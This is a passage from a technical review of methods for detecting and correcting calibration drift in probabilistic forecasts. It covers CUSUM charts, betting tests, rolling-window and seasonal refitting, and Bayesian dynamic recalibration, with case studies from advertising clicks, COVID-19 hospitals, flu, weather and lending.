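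In a simulation with one outcome per step, forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each step, the charts raised alarms after the following average numbers of outcomes.

| True state of the forecasts | Average outcomes until an alarm |
|---|---|
| Calibrated | 225 to 234 |
| Right odds are double the stated odds | 37 |
| Right odds are half the stated odds | 38 |
| Forecasts too cautious (right logits are double the stated ones) | 43 |
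| Forecasts too extreme (right logits are half the stated ones) | 28 |

These changes are large, each chart was tuned to exactly the change that had occurred, and few users would accept a false alarm every 200 or so outcomes. By a standard approximation, a chart tuned to the move from 30% to 33% and set to give one false alarm per 10,000 outcomes on average would take about 1,100 outcomes to detect that move.

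The researchers also tested the chart on a neural network that distinguishes vehicles from animals in photographs. They left birds and aeroplanes out of the training data and the calibration set, then monitored 7,500 new images. The chart raised no alarm during the first 3,500, which contained no birds or aeroplanes. From image 3,501 on, half the images showed birds or aeroplanes, and the chart raised an alarm at image 3,533. A new kind of case that made up only a small share of the images would have taken longer to detect.

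Of four charts tuned to different changes, only two raised an alarm here, the one for forecasts that are too low and the one for forecasts that are too extreme. Users who don't know what kind of drift to expect therefore need several charts, and each one adds false alarms. After an alarm, Franck and colleagues advise looking for the cause before recalibrating.

### Dynamic calibration curves

An alarm does not tell the user what the right map is now. Davis, in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, proposes keeping a calibration curve that changes with every outcome. In its simplest form, the curve is a logistic map m with intercept a and slope b, and each outcome y for a forecast p moves them slightly:

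a ← a + η(y − m(p)) and b ← b + η(y − m(p)) logit p.

The constant η sets how fast the curve adapts. With η = 0.01, if the curve puts an event at 30% and the event happens, the intercept rises by 0.007. A larger η follows drift faster but also responds more to chance variation.

The second part of the system tracks the gap between the forecasts and the curve. It keeps a window of recent gaps and tests every split of the window into an older and a newer part. Because it tests many splits, it requires stronger evidence for each one than a single test would need. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, the system drops the older part, so the window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change. If the gap has grown, the system also raises an alarm, and the cases left in the window are the natural data for refitting the map.

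Davis designed this method for any model that forecasts a yes-or-no outcome. Franck and colleagues describe it as limited to logistic regression models, but the broader scope seems right, since the curve uses only forecasts and outcomes.

### Tests that allow constant checking

The ratios in the CUSUM chart can also be treated as bets. Start with one dollar, and after each outcome multiply it by the probability of the outcome under g divided by its probability under the forecast. For a forecast of 30% and doubled odds, the money grows by a factor of 1.54 if the event happens and shrinks to 0.77 of its value if it does not. If the forecast is calibrated, the average factor is

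0.3 × 1.54 + 0.7 × 0.77 = 1,

so the bet is fair. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in a fair game of this kind, the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money is at most 1 in 20. A user can therefore check after every outcome, for as long as they like, and declare the forecaster miscalibrated if the money reaches 20 dollars. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole future.

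If the odds have doubled from the start, reaching 20 dollars takes about 52 outcomes at a forecast of 30%. If the probability has moved only from 30% to 33%, it takes about 1,400 outcomes with a bet tuned to that change. A user who is unsure what change to look for can split the dollar among several bets, because a mixture of fair games is also fair.

This test is slow to detect a change that comes late. During 1,000 calibrated outcomes, the bet on doubled odds loses almost all its money, and after the odds do double, it needs about 950 outcomes to get back to one dollar. The CUSUM chart avoids this by never letting its sum fall below zero, which is equivalent to topping the money up to one dollar whenever it falls lower. However, the chart will eventually raise a false alarm even if the forecasts stay calibrated forever. The betting test is better for checking whether a forecaster has been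 calibrated since a given date, and the chart is better for continuous monitoring.

### Outcomes that arrive late

All these methods need outcomes, so waiting for them delays detection. Suppose a hospital makes ten forecasts a day, each near 30%, of whether a patient will die within 30 days. Making 1,860 forecasts takes 186 days, and the last outcome is known 30 days later. The heart-disease calculator published in 2013 forecasts ten-year risk, so it could not be fully checked before 2023. Late outcomes also weaken the betting test, because new forecasts are made before the outcomes of earlier ones are known. A flu outbreak can then affect many pending forecasts at once, so the bets are no longer a series of separate fair games.

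Using whichever outcomes arrive first can make the data appear to drift when they haven't. Suppose that of 100 loans, 15 default and 20 are repaid early within two years, and the other 65 are repaid at the end of year three. After two years, 15 of the 35 finished loans have defaulted, a rate of 43%, though the true rate is 15%. The LendingClub data have this problem because they leave out loans that were still unresolved when the records end, and Shoeibi and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise in defaults between 2013 and 2016 came from this. A lender can avoid the bias by counting only loans whose full term has passed, but this takes longer. Counting defaults in the first year is faster, but it is reliable only if errors about early defaults resemble errors about later ones.

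Some warning signs can be detected without outcome data. In *Validation is not enough*, missing inputs and delays in the data often appeared before calibration got worse, and they were more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patient population were. A hospital can track missing inputs and delays daily, but this cannot detect a change in risk among patients whose records look the same as before.

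Finally, some outcomes depend on the forecast itself. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* warns that putting a model into practice can worsen its performance, because its use changes the link between patients' characteristics and their outcomes. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves it. The observed rate is then 20%, and every monitoring method described here would eventually raise an alarm. A map refitted to those outcomes would lower the next forecast to 20%, and if doctors then withheld the treatment, the risk would return to 40%.

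## Does refitting on recent data solve the problem?

Refitting an outdated map on only recent outcomes works well if the forecaster's errors are large and last longer than the period used for refitting. If the errors change from day to day, a map fitted to yesterday's outcomes can make today's forecasts worse.

### The window trade-off

The simplest scheme is a rolling window. The user fits the recalibration map to the latest n forecasts and their outcomes, and each new case replaces the oldest. A longer window makes the estimate of the map less noisy but includes more outdated cases.

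Suppose the right map rises steadily by δ per observation. The cases in the window are n/2 observations old on average, so the fitted map is about δn/2 too low. The estimation error falls as the window grows, in proportion to n^(−1/3) for isotonic regression and n^(−1/2) for a two-parameter map such as Platt scaling. With the constants of proportionality set to 1, the total error is

δn/2 + n^(−1/3) for isotonic regression, and

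δn/2 + n^(−1/2) for Platt scaling.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window lengths:

n = (2/(3δ))^(3/4) for isotonic regression, and

n = δ^(−2/3) for Platt scaling.

If δ = 0.00001, the right probability moves by one percentage point every 1,000 observations. This is the middle row of the table.

| Drift per 1,000 observations | Best window, isotonic | Total error, isotonic | Best window, Platt | Total error, Platt |
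|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 740 | 0.148 | 460 | 0.070 |
| 1 point | 4,100 | 0.083 | 2,150 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 points | 23,300 | 0.047 | 10,000 | 0.015 |

With drift, the errors in the table are the lowest a rolling window can reach, whereas without it a user could make the estimation error as small as they liked by collecting more data. The errors shrink slowly as the drift slows. To halve the total error, the drift has to be 16 times slower for isotonic regression and 8 times slower for Platt scaling.

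The exact length of the window matters less. In the middle row, halving the best Platt window raises the total error by 11%, and doubling it raises the error by 14%. Making it four times as long raises the error by two thirds.

Platt scaling has the smaller error here because the calculation assumes that its formula has the right shape. If the best two-parameter curve is off by 5 points, Platt scaling's total error in the middle row is also about 0.08, so it no longer has an advantage.

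### What the calculation omits

The large-sample figures given earlier for a calibrated forecaster imply constants of about 0.57 for Platt scaling and 0.44 for isotonic regression, rather than 1. With these values, the best windows in the middle row shorten to about 1,500 and 2,200 cases respectively, and the total errors fall to 0.022 and 0.045.

Real drift is rarely steady. If the correct recalibration map jumps by 10 points, a map fitted on the last 2,000 cases is still 5 points off after 1,000 new outcomes and catches up only after 2,000. If the errors follow the seasons, a map fitted on a few weeks of data always lags behind them, and one fitted on a full year averages over them and so fails to correct them. When outcomes come in runs, they contain less information than the same number of independent outcomes, so the estimation error is larger than the formula gives.

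If outcomes also arrive d observations late and the user refits only every k observations, the data behind a forecast are on average n/2 + k/2 + d observations old, and the bias is δ times that. These two delays add the same amount to the bias at every window length, so in this calculation they don't change the best window.

The delay before outcomes arrive seems to matter in practice. *Training on the Future* (2026) tested methods that keep correcting numerical forecasts of time series as outcomes come in. When outcomes arrived later, the methods worked best with a longer memory and slower adjustment. A likely reason is that many errors are temporary and may be over by the time a user learns of them, so only lasting errors are worth correcting.

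The best memory length can also change over time. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) corrected forecasts on electricity data that included a pandemic lockdown. The best length was much shorter during the lockdown than in the periods around it, so no single length was best throughout.

### Advertising clicks

Refitting on a rolling window should suit online advertising, because outcomes arrive quickly and in huge numbers. A typical system sets its bid by multiplying the estimated probability that a user will click on an advertisement by the value of a click, so forecasts that are too high lead to bids that are too high.

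Correcting forecasts with recent data can make their calibration worse. Pan, Ao and colleagues (2019) found this in *Field-aware Calibration*, where one dataset covered ten days of traffic from the mobile advertising company Avazu. They trained on six days, fitted the corrections on the next two and tested on the last two. They measured calibration within groups of cases that share a feature, as one might check a loan model separately for each state. By this measure, Platt scaling and isotonic regression made the Avazu forecasts worse, which they attributed to differences between the fitting and test days. They proposed a neural network, trained on the fitting days, that combines the original forecast with all the other features. It did better in their tests, but it is partly a new forecaster and can change the ranking of cases.

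Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use*, returned to the Avazu data to measure how often recalibration does harm. The data contain 40.4 million impressions (occasions when a user saw an advertisement) from October 21 to 30, 2014, with a click-through rate (CTR) of 17%. Liu trained a logistic regression and two neural networks on five days, tested them on each of the next four, and then repeated the experiment with all the dates moved one day later. For comparison, Liu also trained the models on a random split of all ten days. Liu ran everything three times with different random seeds because neural network results depend on the random numbers used in training.

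The random split made the forecasts look better calibrated than they were. The logistic regression had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.51 percentage points on the random split and 0.92 points on the first day after training. In all three runs, its ECE on the random split was 55% to 62% of its ECE on that first day. For the neural networks, this ratio varied too much to give a firm figure. Across all models, the random split gave the lower error in 20 to 23 of the 24 combinations of model and test day, depending on the run.

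The error did not grow over time. In the first experiment, the logistic regression's average error on the four successive test days was 0.91, 1.16, 0.82 and 0.57 points. The errors also changed direction, with all three models forecasting too few clicks on the Sunday and Monday and too many on the Wednesday.

Liu then fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the six hours before each test day. For the first test day, Liu used its first six hours and tested on the rest. This gave 48 corrections across three models, eight test days and two methods. The best removed 61% of the calibration error, but between 14 and 17 of the 48 increased the error, depending on the run.

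In the worst case, Platt scaling raised the logistic regression's error from 0.54 to 1.12 points. The evening before, the model's forecasts had been 0.71 points too low on average, so the correction raised them. On the test day, the uncorrected forecasts were already 0.31 points too high, so the correction left them about 1.0 points too high on average, which accounts for most of the final error.

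Too little data cannot explain this, because the six-hour windows held between 620,000 and a million impressions, enough to estimate Platt scaling's two parameters almost exactly. Liu tried windows from 1 to 24 hours on the last three test days of each experiment. The table pools the three runs, so each method has 54 corrections at each window length.

| Hours before the test day | Typical impressions | Isotonic corrections that did harm | Platt corrections that did harm | Average change in ECE, isotonic | Average change in ECE, Platt |
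|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,000 | 28 of 54 | 20 of 54 | +0.07 points | −0.02 points |
| 3 | 280,000 | 29 | 23 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| 6 | 740,000 | 25 | 19 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| 12 | 1,860,000 | 2 | 10 | −0.34 | −0.16 |
| 24 | 3,830,000 | 9 | 22 | −0.31 | −0.10 |

Twelve hours was clearly better than six, but 24 hours brought back much of the harm, mainly for Platt scaling. Isotonic regression kept most of its average gain.

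The 12-hour window beat the one-hour window mainly because it covered more time. Liu fitted on a random 5% of the 12-hour window, which gave about as many impressions as the one-hour window. This sample recovered 88% of the 12-hour window's advantage, and the fitting was 20 to 25 times faster. If errors shift from hour to hour, a million impressions from one evening are closer to six observations of the day's error than to a million, so the n in the window formula should count hours.

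The harm at 24 hours is harder to explain. Liu tried six-hour windows of different ages, and calibration error did not rise steadily with age. The window from noon to 6 p.m. gave about three quarters of the 12-hour window's gain, the evening window gave almost none, and windows from midnight to noon made calibration worse on average. This suggests that some hours are more like the following day than others, but the afternoon window also had the most data. Because every test day began at midnight, windows of the same age covered the same hours, so the effects of age and time of day can't be separated.

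In a simulated auction, recalibration changed profit only slightly, by between −0.21% and +0.26%. The winner in this kind of auction pays the next-highest bid, so a slightly wrong bid mostly wins or loses impressions that would have roughly broken even. The log score also changed little, by at most 0.0009 on scores of about 0.4. The evidence comes from one company and ten days, and the two experiments share most of those days, so the 12-hour figure is not a general rule. Elsewhere, it probably still makes sense to use a window that covers the cycle in which the errors vary, and to test its length on several later periods.

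### COVID-19 patients

Refitting did far better on hospital data where the change was large and lasting. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) studied 34,912 COVID-19 patients at Northwell Health, a group of hospitals around New York City. They built three models on patients from the first weeks of the pandemic to forecast 28-day survival after admission. Of the patients from those weeks, 77.0% survived that long, compared with 89.1% of the 25,677 patients admitted over the next two years.

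Without updates, the average gap between forecast and observed survival on the later patients was 11.9 percentage points for Northwell's own model, about the size of the rise in survival. The area under the curve (AUC) hardly moved, from 0.772 to 0.758. Levy and colleagues corrected the forecasts as follows:

1. After every 500 new patients, compute the calibration error of the current model on the latest 2,000.
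2. If the average gap is more than 3 points, refit the correction on those 2,000 patients.
3. Wait 28 days before using the new correction, because the outcomes of the latest patients are not yet known.

They compared several ways of refitting. The table shows the average calibration error on the later patients.

| Update | Northwell's model | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
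| None | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.109 |
| New intercept only | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Refit of every coefficient | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Refit with a new choice of variables | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

Changing only the intercept removed more than 80% of the error in every model. As with the LendingClub loans, most of the drift was evidently in the overall rate of the outcome, in this case death. Refitting the whole model was no better on average than logistic recalibration, which needs fewer patients. Over a wide range of risk thresholds, doctors would have done worse by acting on the original forecasts than by following the better of two policies, treating everyone or treating no one. Acting on the updated forecasts was usually better than both.

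The table somewhat understates the errors. Levy and colleagues chose the window and the 3-point threshold by replaying the data up to November 2021, which covers most of the test period. They also pooled two years of forecasts, so forecasts that were too high in one wave could cancel out forecasts that were too low in another. Neither problem could account for a drop from 12 points to 2. A version they tried that ignored the 28-day wait made the updates look better than they could have been in use, so any test of refitting needs to include the delay.

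Recalibration worked here because the hospitals' error was about 12 points and kept the same direction for long periods, while the chance error in the overall death rate estimated from 2,000 patients was only about 0.7 points. It often failed on Avazu, where the errors were about 1 point or less and could change direction overnight.

### Similar periods instead of recent ones

Refitting on a rolling window relies on the assumption that the recent past is the best guide to the near future. Seasonal errors break this assumption. For recalibrating a February flu forecast, forecasts from previous Februaries may be more useful than those from December.

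The flu study by Rumack and colleagues used this idea, correcting each forecast with probability integral transform (PIT) values from nearby weeks of other seasons. The forecasts came from a contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and covered ten regions and the nation as a whole. Each of the eight other seasons supplied 77 values (7 weeks in 11 places), for a total of 616. Rumack and colleagues pooled the places because one place alone would have given only 56.

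Choosing the range of weeks involves the same trade-off as choosing the length of a rolling window. The widest ranges slightly hurt the two-parameter correction because they mixed different phases of the epidemic. The narrowest ranges did much more harm to the flexible correction, which needs more data. A range of three weeks on either side worked well for both corrections.

The two-parameter correction needed only two seasons of data (about 150 PIT values) to improve the log score averaged over the 27 forecasters, and the flexible correction needed four (about 300). These values are not independent, since one national epidemic affects all 11 places. With all the data, recalibration improved the average score about as much as moving the forecast one week closer to the event. Rumack and colleagues also combined all 27 forecasters' forecasts. Correcting the combined forecast worked better than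 correcting each forecaster before combining, which fits the earlier finding that averages of calibrated forecasts tend to be underconfident.

The method did worse on the contest's seasonal targets, which were the week the flu season starts, the week it peaks, and the height of the peak. This is because each season has only one start and one peak, and once each has passed, forecasters are nearly certain of the answer.

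A forecaster in April may put almost all the probability on the week that did turn out to be the peak. The forecast is a histogram with one bar per week, so the outcome falls in the middle of a bar that holds nearly all the probability, and the PIT value is about 0.5. Many values near 0.5 look like underconfidence, so a correction fitted to them makes forecasts narrower. If the same correction is applied in a season that has not yet peaked, it makes an uncertain forecast too confident.

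Matching forecasts by calendar week cannot prevent this, since the flu peaks at different times in different years. Rumack and colleagues suggest matching on whether cases are rising or falling, but nobody can be sure a peak was the peak until several weeks later. They suggest using all past PIT values for a disease without seasons, and only the most recent forecasts where errors change slowly, citing a study that did so successfully for COVID-19.

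Recalibrating on old seasons requires that the forecaster has not changed. The flu forecasters met this condition because each team ran its current method on all nine past seasons. This approach also works in general when a forecasting system changes, provided the developers can rerun the new version on old data without giving it later information. The user then immediately has a long calibration set for the new version.

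### Forty days or several years of weather

Weather services face both problems, because their models' errors vary with the season and the services also change the models. *Remember the past* (Lang, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) compared rolling windows with longer records for correcting the European weather centre's 50-run temperature forecasts. The forecasts were for 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 12 to 72 hours ahead.

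The correction turns the runs into a normal distribution. Its mean is a linear function of the runs' mean, and the logarithm of its standard deviation is a linear function of theirs, which makes four coefficients per station and forecast time. Lang and colleagues estimated them in four ways:

- The standard window uses the latest 40 days. The 2005 study that introduced it had found that 30 to 45 days worked best, and that longer windows slowly lost accuracy, presumably because of the seasons.
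- The stabilised window also uses 40 days, but starts each day from yesterday's coefficients and lets the fitting program take only one step towards the new best fit.
- The extended window adds the 81 days around the same date in each of up to four earlier years, which gives eight or nine times as much data.
- The smooth model uses all days from four years and lets the coefficients vary gradually with the time of year. The user fits it only once.

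The extended window and the smooth model improved the median continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) by 3% to 5% over the 40-day window. The coefficients from the 40-day window jumped from week to week and followed no clear seasonal pattern in Hamburg, where the weather model needed little correction. The stabilised window did slightly better than the standard one in the plains and worse in the mountains.

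In March 2016, the weather centre moved its model to a finer grid, which changed the height of the ground in the model and so the temperatures it forecast. This should have favoured the 40-day window, because after 40 days it contained only forecasts from the new version. Lang and colleagues fitted the smooth model only on data from before the change and tested it on the two years after. The smooth model still beat the 40-day window in the plains and the foothills of the Alps. At the alpine stations, where the height of the ground matters most, the smooth model and the extended window lost their advantage. They regained it in a later test, when they were fitted on data from both versions.

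In this case, outdated data usually did less harm than too little data. Four coefficients estimated from 40 days are uncertain, and successive days often have similar weather, so 40 days contain fewer than 40 independent cases. The change to the model was also modest away from the mountains, and the 40-day window could well have done better after a more drastic change. A new station has no records from earlier years, so only the two 40-day methods are available in its first year.

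### Refitting on a schedule or on a trigger

A user can refit at fixed intervals or wait for a sign that calibration has worsened. By the window formula, refitting every k observations instead of after each one adds δk/2 to the average bias. With a drift of one point per 1,000 observations, refitting every 500 adds only 0.25 points. Computing is rarely an obstacle, since Liu's refits, run every 12 hours, took one or two seconds each on a small machine.

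Refitting only when the error passes a threshold helps avoid replacing a good recalibration map with a noisier one. In large-sample theory, Platt scaling fitted to 2,000 cases has a typical error of about 1.3 percentage points when the forecasts are spread evenly over the scale. If the existing error is smaller than that, refitting will probably make the forecasts worse. A threshold of 3 points, like the one Levy and colleagues used, avoids most such refits.

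But a trigger helps only if the error it measures persists into the next period. Liu tested a rule that recalibrates by isotonic regression only when the ECE in the latest six hours is above 0.61 points, a threshold taken from the first experiment. In the second experiment, the average error was 0.82 points with the rule, 0.81 with isotonic regression every time and 0.83 with no recalibration. Using Platt scaling every time gave 0.75, although it had been the worse method in the first experiment. The error in the six-hour window only weakly predicted the following day's error, with a correlation of about 0.39.

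Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared schedules and triggers over a longer period. They trained boosted trees on loans issued before 2010 and forecast defaults on loans from each year up to 2018, using 1.35 million loans in all. One policy refitted an isotonic map every year on the previous year's loans, and another retrained the whole model every year on the previous three years' loans.

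The triggered policy measured how much the borrowers' characteristics had changed. It did nothing after small changes. After moderate changes, it recalibrated the model if the ECE was high. After large changes, it retrained the model, and also recalibrated it if the ECE or the AUC was poor. Over the nine years, it retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice.

| Policy | Average ECE | Average Brier score | Average AUC | Year-to-year instability |
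|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.035 | 0.1468 | 0.608 | 0.032 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.026 | 0.1449 | 0.608 | 0.042 |
| Retrain every year | 0.025 | 0.1400 | 0.661 | 0.031 |
| Update when triggered | 0.032 | 0.1429 | 0.641 | 0.029 |

Yearly recalibration lowered the average ECE by about a quarter. It improved the Brier score by 28% as much as yearly retraining did, because the old model ranked borrowers poorly, which no recalibration map can fix. In the pregnancy study by Van Calster and colleagues, recalibration achieved about 95% of the benefit of a refit.

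Rahman and Tabassum favour the triggered policy for its steadiness. They measure instability by adding the average yearly change in AUC to the average yearly change in ECE, and yearly recalibration scored worst because its ECE swung up and down. But this measure counts improvements as instability, and it gives a perfect score to a model that is wrong by 5 points every year. A similar triggered policy with one fewer recalibration had a lower average ECE (0.026 instead of 0.032), but they did not choose it because its instability score was worse.

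The ranking of the policies is also uncertain. With only nine yearly results, the 95% intervals for instability overlap almost completely, at 0.026 to 0.069 for the triggered policy and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining. Rahman and Tabassum chose the trigger's thresholds using the same nine years they used to evaluate it. If loans run for several years, a lender would not know last year's defaults in time to refit on them, so every policy that updates the model would work less well in practice.

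The best evidence for triggers comes from the COVID-19 study, where the error was several times the threshold and any reasonable rule would have detected it. That study did not compare its trigger with the same recalibration on a fixed schedule, so it does not show that waiting for the trigger was better. When errors are small, refitting on a fixed schedule with a long window looks at least as good as the triggers tested so far, provided the user checks on later data that the refitted map does better than no correction.

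Rahman and Tabassum also give a reason for triggers that does not depend on accuracy. In a bank, a sudden shift in the forecasts may force risk committees and regulators to approve new cut-offs for lending. Each update then takes weeks of work, so a bank may prefer to accept a known error of a point or two for another year.

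## Can the correction be modelled as changing over time?

A rolling window gives full weight to every outcome inside it and none to older ones. The alternative is to specify in advance how the parameters of the recalibration map are likely to change, then update them after each outcome. The user still has to decide how fast the map can change, but does not have to discard old outcomes all at once.

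### Forgetting factors

The correction can be modelled as changing over time by letting the parameters a and b of Platt scaling, logit m(p) = a + b logit p, shift a little before each outcome. With a fixed map, the Bayesian posterior after one outcome becomes the prior for the next. If the parameters can move, that posterior is too narrow, so its variance has to be increased a little first. *Dynamic Logistic Regression and Dynamic Model Averaging for Binary Classification* (McCormick, Raftery and colleagues, 2012) does this by dividing the variance by a forgetting factor λ, a number slightly below 1. Raftery and others had earlier used the same method to make predictions in a steel mill. It works for logistic regression with any predictors, and it recalibrates forecasts when the only predictor is the logit of the forecast.

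To see how it works, keep b fixed at 1 and let only the intercept a move. Let V be the variance of a.

1. Before the next forecast, replace V with V/λ.
2. Issue the corrected forecast q = m(p), using the current a.
3. When the outcome y arrives, add q(1 − q) to 1/V, which gives a new and smaller V.
4. Move the intercept: a ← a + V(y − q).

The last step has the same form as the update in Davis's dynamic calibration curves, with the variance V in place of the fixed constant η. If λ = 1, V shrinks towards zero as outcomes accumulate and the map gradually stops changing. If λ is below 1, V settles near (1 − λ)/(q(1 − q)), where each new outcome adds as much information as the forgetting removes. With λ = 0.99 and forecasts of about 30%, V settles at 0.048, so an event raises the intercept by 0.033. With λ = 0.9997, an event raises the intercept by only 0.001.

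An outcome k steps old has weight λᵏ, and the weights add up to 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.99, the total weight is therefore that of about 100 new outcomes, and an outcome 69 steps old counts half as much as a new one. Choosing λ involves the same trade-off as choosing the length of a window.

McCormick and colleagues use the data to adjust the amount of forgetting. After each outcome they compute the update twice, once with λ = 1 and once with a preset value such as 0.99, and keep the version that gave the outcome the higher probability. In a simulation of 20,000 cases in which the true coefficients drifted and jumped once, the method had a Brier score of 0.12, against 0.14 for ordinary logistic regression. They also forecast whether a child would have a keyhole operation, using records of 72,189 children who had their appendix removed between 1996 and 2002, when the share of keyhole operations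 rose from 6% to 24%. The dynamic method and the best of 512 fixed regressions both had Brier scores of about 0.14, but the fixed regressions included a term for each calendar year, which a forecaster could not estimate until that year's data were in.

### A map that may jump

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, apply this kind of updating to medical risk forecasts. Their simpler method, which they call BLR, puts a normal prior on θ = (a, b) and updates it after every outcome on the assumption that θ never changes. The second method, MarBLR, adds a Markov prior, in which each day's parameters depend only on the previous day's:

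θ_t = θ_{t−1} + W_t ε_t.

Here W_t is 1 with a small probability α and 0 otherwise, and ε_t is a normal random step whose covariance is δ² times the current posterior covariance. A jump therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + δ². McCormick's forgetting with λ = 0.99 multiplies the variance by 1.01, so it corresponds to a jump with δ² = 0.01 before every outcome.

Nobody observes when the jumps happen, and T outcomes allow 2ᵀ possible histories. Feng and colleagues avoid listing them with an approximation:

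1. Keep two normal distributions for θ, one for the case where the parameters jumped before the latest outcome and one for the case where they did not, and a probability for each case.
2. Split each of them into a version with a new jump and a version without, which makes four.
3. Issue the average forecast of the four, weighted by their probabilities.
4. When the outcome arrives, move each of the four as in the intercept example, and multiply its probability by the probability it gave to the outcome.
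5. Merge the four into two again by averaging, and repeat.

McCormick and colleagues choose between forgetting and not forgetting after each outcome. MarBLR averages over both, using a prior under which jumps are rare, so a single odd outcome should change the map less.

### Two kinds of regret

Feng and colleagues prove two guarantees about the average log score over the whole period. The first limits what they call Type I regret, which is how much worse the updated forecasts score than forecasts from the original map. The second limits Type II regret, which is how much worse the updated forecasts score than those from the best sequence of maps chosen in hindsight, given a set of dates on which the map may change. Updating too eagerly increases Type I regret, while updating too slowly increases Type II regret.

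For a map with d parameters and T outcomes, the limit on BLR's Type I regret is, up to constants,

(d/T) log(1 + T/d).

MarBLR's limit has an additional term,

d α log(1 + δ²T/d).

With two parameters, the first expression is 0.022 after 500 outcomes and 0.0017 after 10,000. The additional term doesn't shrink, and with α = 0.001 and δ² = 0.1 it grows from 0.007 to 0.012 over the same period. In return, MarBLR has a better limit on Type II regret when the right map changes a few times. BLR can only approach the best single map, so its limit rises with how far that map is from the right one at each time and how long the difference lasts.

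The guarantees hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary, and they don't require the logistic formula or the prior to be right. The user can therefore set the prior by working backwards from an acceptable loss. In most of their experiments, Feng and colleagues chose priors that kept the Type I limit at 5% of the original model's log score. However, the guarantees limit the average log score, not calibration error, and the updated forecasts can still be worse than the originals for a while or in a subgroup of patients. In the simulations, they were sometimes worse for short periods.

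### Simulated patients and lung disease

In the simulation closest to ordinary recalibration, Feng and colleagues used boosted trees to forecast the risk of 500 patients who arrived one at a time. The relation between the patients' characteristics and their outcomes shifted at the start and again later. They fitted the first map on 100 cases and ran the experiment 50 times. They measured calibration with an index based on the squared gaps between the forecasts and a fitted calibration curve, on which zero means perfect calibration.

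| Method | Calibration index | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original map | 0.910 | 0.580 |
| Small gradient steps after each outcome | 0.494 | 0.561 |
| Refit on all outcomes so far | 0.403 | 0.558 |
| BLR | 0.346 | 0.556 |
| MarBLR | 0.301 | 0.555 |

Updating by any of the four methods removed close to half of the calibration error or more, and the choice of method mattered less. A single map worked badly for the smaller of the two patient groups. MarBLR's index was 0.590 for that group, which made up 20% of patients, and 0.176 for the other 80%. Separate corrections narrowed the gap, with indices of 0.498 and 0.233, but a small group provides few outcomes for estimating its own map.

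The test on real data replayed 108,002 hospital admissions in San Francisco from 2012 to 2020. Of these, 2,756 led to a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. Feng and colleagues trained boosted trees on the first 2,500 admissions and fitted the original map on the next 1,000. In that second group, 5.2% of patients had the disease, compared with 2.5% of later patients, so the original forecasts for the later patients were much too high on average.

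| Method | Calibration index | Log score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original map | 1.526 | 0.099 | 0.904 |
| BLR | 0.693 | 0.082 | 0.906 |
| MarBLR | 0.450 | 0.079 | 0.907 |
| Retrain the trees regularly | 0.657 | 0.078 | 0.924 |
| MarBLR, combining old and retrained trees | 0.482 | 0.072 | 0.925 |

MarBLR, which allows for jumps, had a calibration index a third lower than BLR's, and their 95% intervals do not overlap (0.411 to 0.490 against 0.624 to 0.762). After several years, BLR still gives the earliest patients as much weight as the latest. Feng and colleagues nevertheless consider BLR sufficient in most cases, because it has fewer settings to choose and the two methods performed almost equally in the simulations. They did not compare either method with refitting the map on a rolling window of recent patients, so the study doesn't show whether modelling the change works better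 than refitting.

Retraining improved the ranking of patients but left larger calibration errors than MarBLR. In the last row, the same updating method sets the weights of the old and retrained trees. The weight of the retrained trees starts at zero and rises only if they forecast well, which protects patients from a bad retraining.

### Updating whole clinical models

Other medical researchers have used forgetting to update every coefficient of a risk model. In *Comparing Predictive Performance of Time Invariant and Time Variant Clinical Prediction Models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues studied deaths after 10,770 heart operations at a hospital in Manchester. They fitted their models on the 3,021 operations from 2009 to 2011 and tested them on later operations, up to mid-2019. The continually updated model used a forgetting factor of 0.9997, which gives an effective sample size of about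 3,300 operations. It was about as well calibrated as a model recalibrated once a year, and both did better than a model that was never updated. The continually updated model also ranked patients best, with an AUC of 0.778.

The worst model extrapolated a linear trend. Jenkins and colleagues let its intercept change linearly over time, fitted on the first three years. The death rate rose from 3.0% in those years to 4.1% in the later ones, but the fitted line rose much further. Over the test period, the true odds of death were about half of what this model forecast, and its AUC was only 0.686. A model that assumes small random shifts is safer than a trend extrapolated from a short record, because it treats rises and falls as equally likely and updates its estimate after each outcome.

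All of these methods can fail when change is rapid. Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, forecast deaths from COVID-19 among a million patients in the UK. They updated the model every three months and tested each version on the following period. The table shows the logarithm of the ratio of actual to forecast deaths, so zero is ideal and 0.7 means twice as many deaths as forecast.

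| Test period | No update | New baseline risk only | Full refit | Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2020 | −2.12 | −0.79 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 0.56 | 3.16 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| February to April 2021 | −0.49 | −0.66 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

The model whose baseline risk came from the quiet months before November 2020 forecast about one death for every 24 that occurred in the winter wave. The refitted and Bayesian models avoided this, probably because they included the current infection rate in each patient's region. That rate had risen by then, so it could reveal the wave in advance when past outcomes could not. By the spring, though, the model that nobody had updated had the smallest error.

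### Moving a Beta map along the gradient

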